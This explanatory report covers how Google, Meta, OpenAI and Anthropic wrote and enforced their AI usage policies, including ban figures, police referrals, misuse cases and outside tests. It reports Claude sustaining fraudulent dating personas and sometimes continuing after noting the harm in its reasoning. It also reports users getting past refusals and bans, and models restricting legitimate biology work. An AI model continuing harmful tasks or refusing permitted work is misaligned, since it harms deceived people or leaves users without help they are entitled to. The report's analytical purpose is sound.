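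Google broadened its exceptions in 2024. In 2023 its policy stated only one, which exempted scientific, educational, documentary or artistic work from the rule on sexually explicit material. The 2024 version applied similar exceptions to the whole policy and added one for substantial public benefit. A novelist who wanted a realistic drug deal in a story could then argue that an exception applied, which the earlier policy gave no basis for. Google mentioned the new exceptions when it announced the update, but also said there were no new policies.

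Other changes made less difference. Google dropped its rule against encouraging users to commit "any type of crimes", which the ban on facilitating illegal activities already covered. It split its single rule on fraud and malware in two, placing "phishing, or malware" under security and "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" under misinformation. The 2023 text had already named phishing and malware, although Google's announcement presented the explicit wording as new.

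### Meta's stable text and its exception for national security

Meta's rules on these subjects have barely changed. The policy for Llama 2, released in July 2023, already contained the wording on guns and drugs quoted earlier from the policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025. After Llama 2, Meta added references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons and a ban on removing the model's safety measures.

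Policy changes also apply differently to open-weight models. When OpenAI or Anthropic revises its policy, the new rules apply to everyone who keeps using the service. Meta issues a policy with each generation of Llama, so anyone still running Llama 2 remains under the terms that came with it.

The largest change in Meta's position came outside its policy. On 4 November 2024 the company announced that it was making Llama available to American government agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. This was roughly the same decision as OpenAI's, but Meta kept the ban on military uses in its policy for Llama 4.

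### Where the companies have moved together and apart

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all added terms for governments that are less strict than their rules for other users. Anthropic's clause on tailored government contracts was in place by June 2024, Meta's announcement followed that November, and OpenAI's approval requirement was in its policy by October 2025. Google added general exceptions but none specific to governments. The other three companies' policies now also refer to chemical and biological weapons, but Google's does not.

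The developers have moved in different directions on whether legality matters. Anthropic has increasingly tied its rules on drugs and weapons sales to the law, which makes them easier on people in lawful businesses. OpenAI replaced "illegal" with "illicit" and extended its weapons rule to procurement, and Google added "regulated". These changes make the wording stricter, or at least less certain, for the same people.

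The policies also differ more in length than they used to. In a count last updated in April 2024, Stanford CRFM found 69 kinds of prohibited use in Anthropic's policy, 46 in OpenAI's and 44 in Meta's. Anthropic has since added whole sections, and the downloadable version of its 2026 text is 17 pages long, according to Rijo. OpenAI still states most of its rules on crime in a few words each.

In 2024, Stanford CRFM found explicit weapons bans at only seven of the 30 developers it examined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had bans, but Google was not among the seven and did not add one when it rewrote its policy that December.

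## What is known about enforcement, and how it has been criticized

Outsiders can read the companies' rules but see little of how they are enforced. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some enforcement totals and describe cases they choose. Journalists and campaign groups have tested what chatbots will help with, and a few users have ended up in court.

### Bans, appeals and reports

The table shows Anthropic's totals for January to June 2026 beside those on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The police figure, which Rijo took from an OpenAI post, covers July to September. Google gives no figures on its page about enforcing its AI policy.

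| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | No overall total |
| Appeals | 398,000 | No overall total |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 42,000 | No overall total |
| Child-safety reports to NCMEC | 15,079 | 126,597 |
| Referrals to police | No total | Over 200 |

The number of accounts a company bans does not show what share of rule-breaking accounts it catches, because that also depends on how many it misses. Anthropic's published total of 11.4 million bans is consistent with catching 90 per cent of the accounts that broke its rules and missing about 1.3 million, or with catching half and missing another 11.4 million.

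One operator can also account for thousands of bans. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes how people affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators switched to another pool of accounts. Bans like these raise the total but have nothing to do with drugs, weapons or scams.

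A company could estimate the violations it misses by having staff read a random sample of conversations, including ones its software had not flagged. Neither company's published totals include such an estimate. Producing one would reduce the privacy of people under no suspicion, because staff would read their private chats.

About 84 per cent of Anthropic's child-safety reports came from hash-matching, so its total mostly measures how often people upload known abuse images. OpenAI made about eight times as many reports, but ChatGPT also has many more users, so the difference is not evidence that OpenAI is stricter.

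### Fraud and weapons cases

The threat reports give more detail about what banned users were doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police. Its members used ChatGPT to translate messages to their targets and to make images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI thinks, based on the scammers' own messages, that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify how much anyone lost.

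OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, so its own monitoring may not have recognised the accounts as a network. Some chats concerned workers' debts, fines and apparent attempts to escape, so some of the people OpenAI banned may have been trafficking victims whom the gang forced to run scams.

Anthropic's main fraud case was larger. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls, so that suspicious customers could see a human face.

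Claude stayed in character in almost all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, because each one looked like ordinary role-play and did not show the charges. In a few exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still continued. Refusals are a weak defence against this sort of fraud because only someone who can see the whole operation would recognise it.

The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned its accounts. By then the group had also built simulation tools that work without Claude.

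Some banned users return. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator regained access within days.

Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it has found. They are good evidence that it catches some large operations, but not of what happens to somebody who asks for a single fake invoice. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related violations has a similar gap because it excludes anyone the company didn't detect.

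### Tests of phishing and violence

Tests by outsiders measure whether a chatbot helps with a harmful request, not whether the company later catches the user.

In 2025 Reuters reporters worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard. According to Carrier Management (2025), a trade magazine that reprinted the Reuters article, they tested six chatbots: Grok, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Most of the chatbots refused when the intent to defraud was plain. The reporters still obtained several dozen phishing emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work.

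They sent these emails to 108 older American volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked, MediaPost reports. Of the five emails that drew clicks, two were written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. None of the emails written by ChatGPT or DeepSeek drew clicks.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the chatbots. Only about a dozen people clicked, and International Finance points out that the test was not designed to compare the chatbots' ability to deceive. Heiding also left out Gemini's emails. All nine emails came from chatbots, so the test cannot show whether chatbot-written scams work better than human-written ones. Still, determined reporters got usable phishing emails from several leading chatbots despite refusals. Google retrained Gemini afterwards, and the other companies have since released newer models.

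The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

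This test is stronger evidence about refusals than the phishing test, because the researchers put the same scenarios to every chatbot and the danger was obvious. But a chatbot that is "willing to help" may offer only what a search engine would, and the results might differ for adult users. Neither this test nor the Reuters one covered drugs.

In a larger test in 2026, Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT's version for teenagers, using accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. It rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". Bonifacic reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) that the product failed in five areas. One complaint was that parents received no alerts about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI disputed the findings, suggesting that much of the testing may have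 finished before the parental controls were fully active. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) covers the test and the stricter limits OpenAI announced three weeks later.

### The Tumbler Ridge attack

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police.

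Much of OpenAI's process had worked, since software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, a person reviewed it and the company closed it. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

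O'Leary told Canada's AI minister that the attacker had got around the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released the attacker's name. OpenAI promised to get better at spotting people who return after a ban, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to review periodically how readily its software flags violence.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria for police referrals "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. This case met the new criteria, but OpenAI evidently had not gone back through its older bans to look for such cases.

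Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Days later OpenAI published its post on violence, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company because the post didn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

The safeguards that OpenAI announced in October 2026 mostly concern what ChatGPT will say. It will give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons involved and how the attackers got them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that this applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so historians will also get less detail. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone fixates on hurting another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this continues. These changes don't settle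 when OpenAI should call the police, which was the decision that mattered in Tumbler Ridge.

### Too few police reports, or too much surveillance

After the attack, Eby called for a national threshold for reporting by AI companies. Others object to the reporting itself. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might pass some to the police. OpenAI says that its reviewers have only limited access to users' information and that it refers only the most serious cases to the police.

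At least one referral has led to a guilty plea. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Police arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. Under the plea deal, he received eight years' probation, with no prison time or felony conviction, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by USA Today.

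Another referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida file also lacked the replies. Without them, an answer to a question from the chatbot may look like a plan.

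OpenAI cites the Brazilian case to support its claim that referrals are "making a positive difference". But it has not disclosed how many of its 200-odd referrals led to charges, or how many turned out to be unfounded. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether its threshold is now too high or too low. A lower threshold would probably catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it would also produce more false alarms.

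Anthropic publishes even less about its referrals. According to Wilkins, its report to Florida police led to a second-degree felony charge against a woman who had told Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa counts another referral within six weeks, concerning a San Francisco user who allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. A published threshold for referrals would be especially useful when the company is judging a threat against its own chief executive.

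More reporting would also require more reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

### Vague rules and missing data

Critics complained that OpenAI's 2024 revision was vague. Vague rules could also lead a company to treat similar users differently. OpenAI relies on its reviewers to prevent this by considering context.

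Anthropic's experience suggests that longer rules would not make enforcement consistent. Its policy has detailed provisions on surveillance, but in one of three linked cases involving Chinese security bodies, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user tried again. In another, it complied across many sessions. The policy's wording was the same throughout, so the difference came from the safeguards.

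A user's intent is hard to judge however a rule is worded. Anthropic banned a Russian buyer who was sourcing goods for defence customers, but each of the buyer's requests for a price quote or a supplier's name looked mundane. The company also concludes that it cannot reliably determine a user's intent in advanced biology, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Clearer rules would still help honest users, who need to know in advance what they may ask.

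Kevin Klyman, who wrote the 2024 Stanford study of 30 developers' policies, pointed out that developers disclosed little about enforcement, which made it difficult to know whether the policies worked. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 40 out of 100 in its 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. The index found that companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release.

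Anthropic now publishes ban totals every six months, and OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report on the same schedule, starting in early 2027. But Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to including the number of bans, referrals by country or the error rate of the system that estimates users' ages. Companies have a good reason to keep their detection methods secret, since violators could use the information to avoid being caught, but that reason does not apply to totals.

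### Wrongful bans and blocked requests

No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign, complains that banned users are often left with "a form and silence". It wants every appeal to get a real review and a stated reason. It cites Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, when the company reversed about 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, or 3.3 per cent.

The newer figures support the campaign more strongly. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic reversed more than one ban for every ten appeals, although the share of banned users who appealed stayed at around 3.5 per cent. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

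Anthropic gave 42,000 people their accounts back and reversed fewer than four bans in every thousand. It can cite both figures in its defence, but the low reversal rate does not show that the other bans were correct. Many of the other accounts probably belonged to resellers and fraudsters who opened new ones instead of appealing, but some people with a good case may never have appealed either, and Anthropic judges the appeals itself. The figures also predate November 2026, when the company gave itself the right to act on suspicion.

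Safeguards can also block lawful work by users who keep their accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that its newest models restrict a wide range of biology questions that have legitimate uses, and describes this as caution. Its verification programmes should help people at established institutions more than self-taught programmers or novelists, who have fewer credentials to show.

### Llama and the Chinese military

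In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Llama to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta replied that any such use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing heavily in its own AI.

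Meta's second point is the better one. Its policy prohibited military use, but Reuters learned of the project from a paper the researchers had published themselves, and Meta could not take the model back. Chinese companies now release capable open-weight models, so an army that obeyed Meta's licence could use many others.

Anthropic, by contrast, detected a similar user's activity itself and banned the accounts. Its September report describes a researcher, apparently linked to the same academy, who used Claude to build software for jamming radar and choosing which air defences to attack first. At one point the researcher set the default targets to 12 sites in Taiwan. But the researcher was already running another model on an internal network, which no ban could affect.
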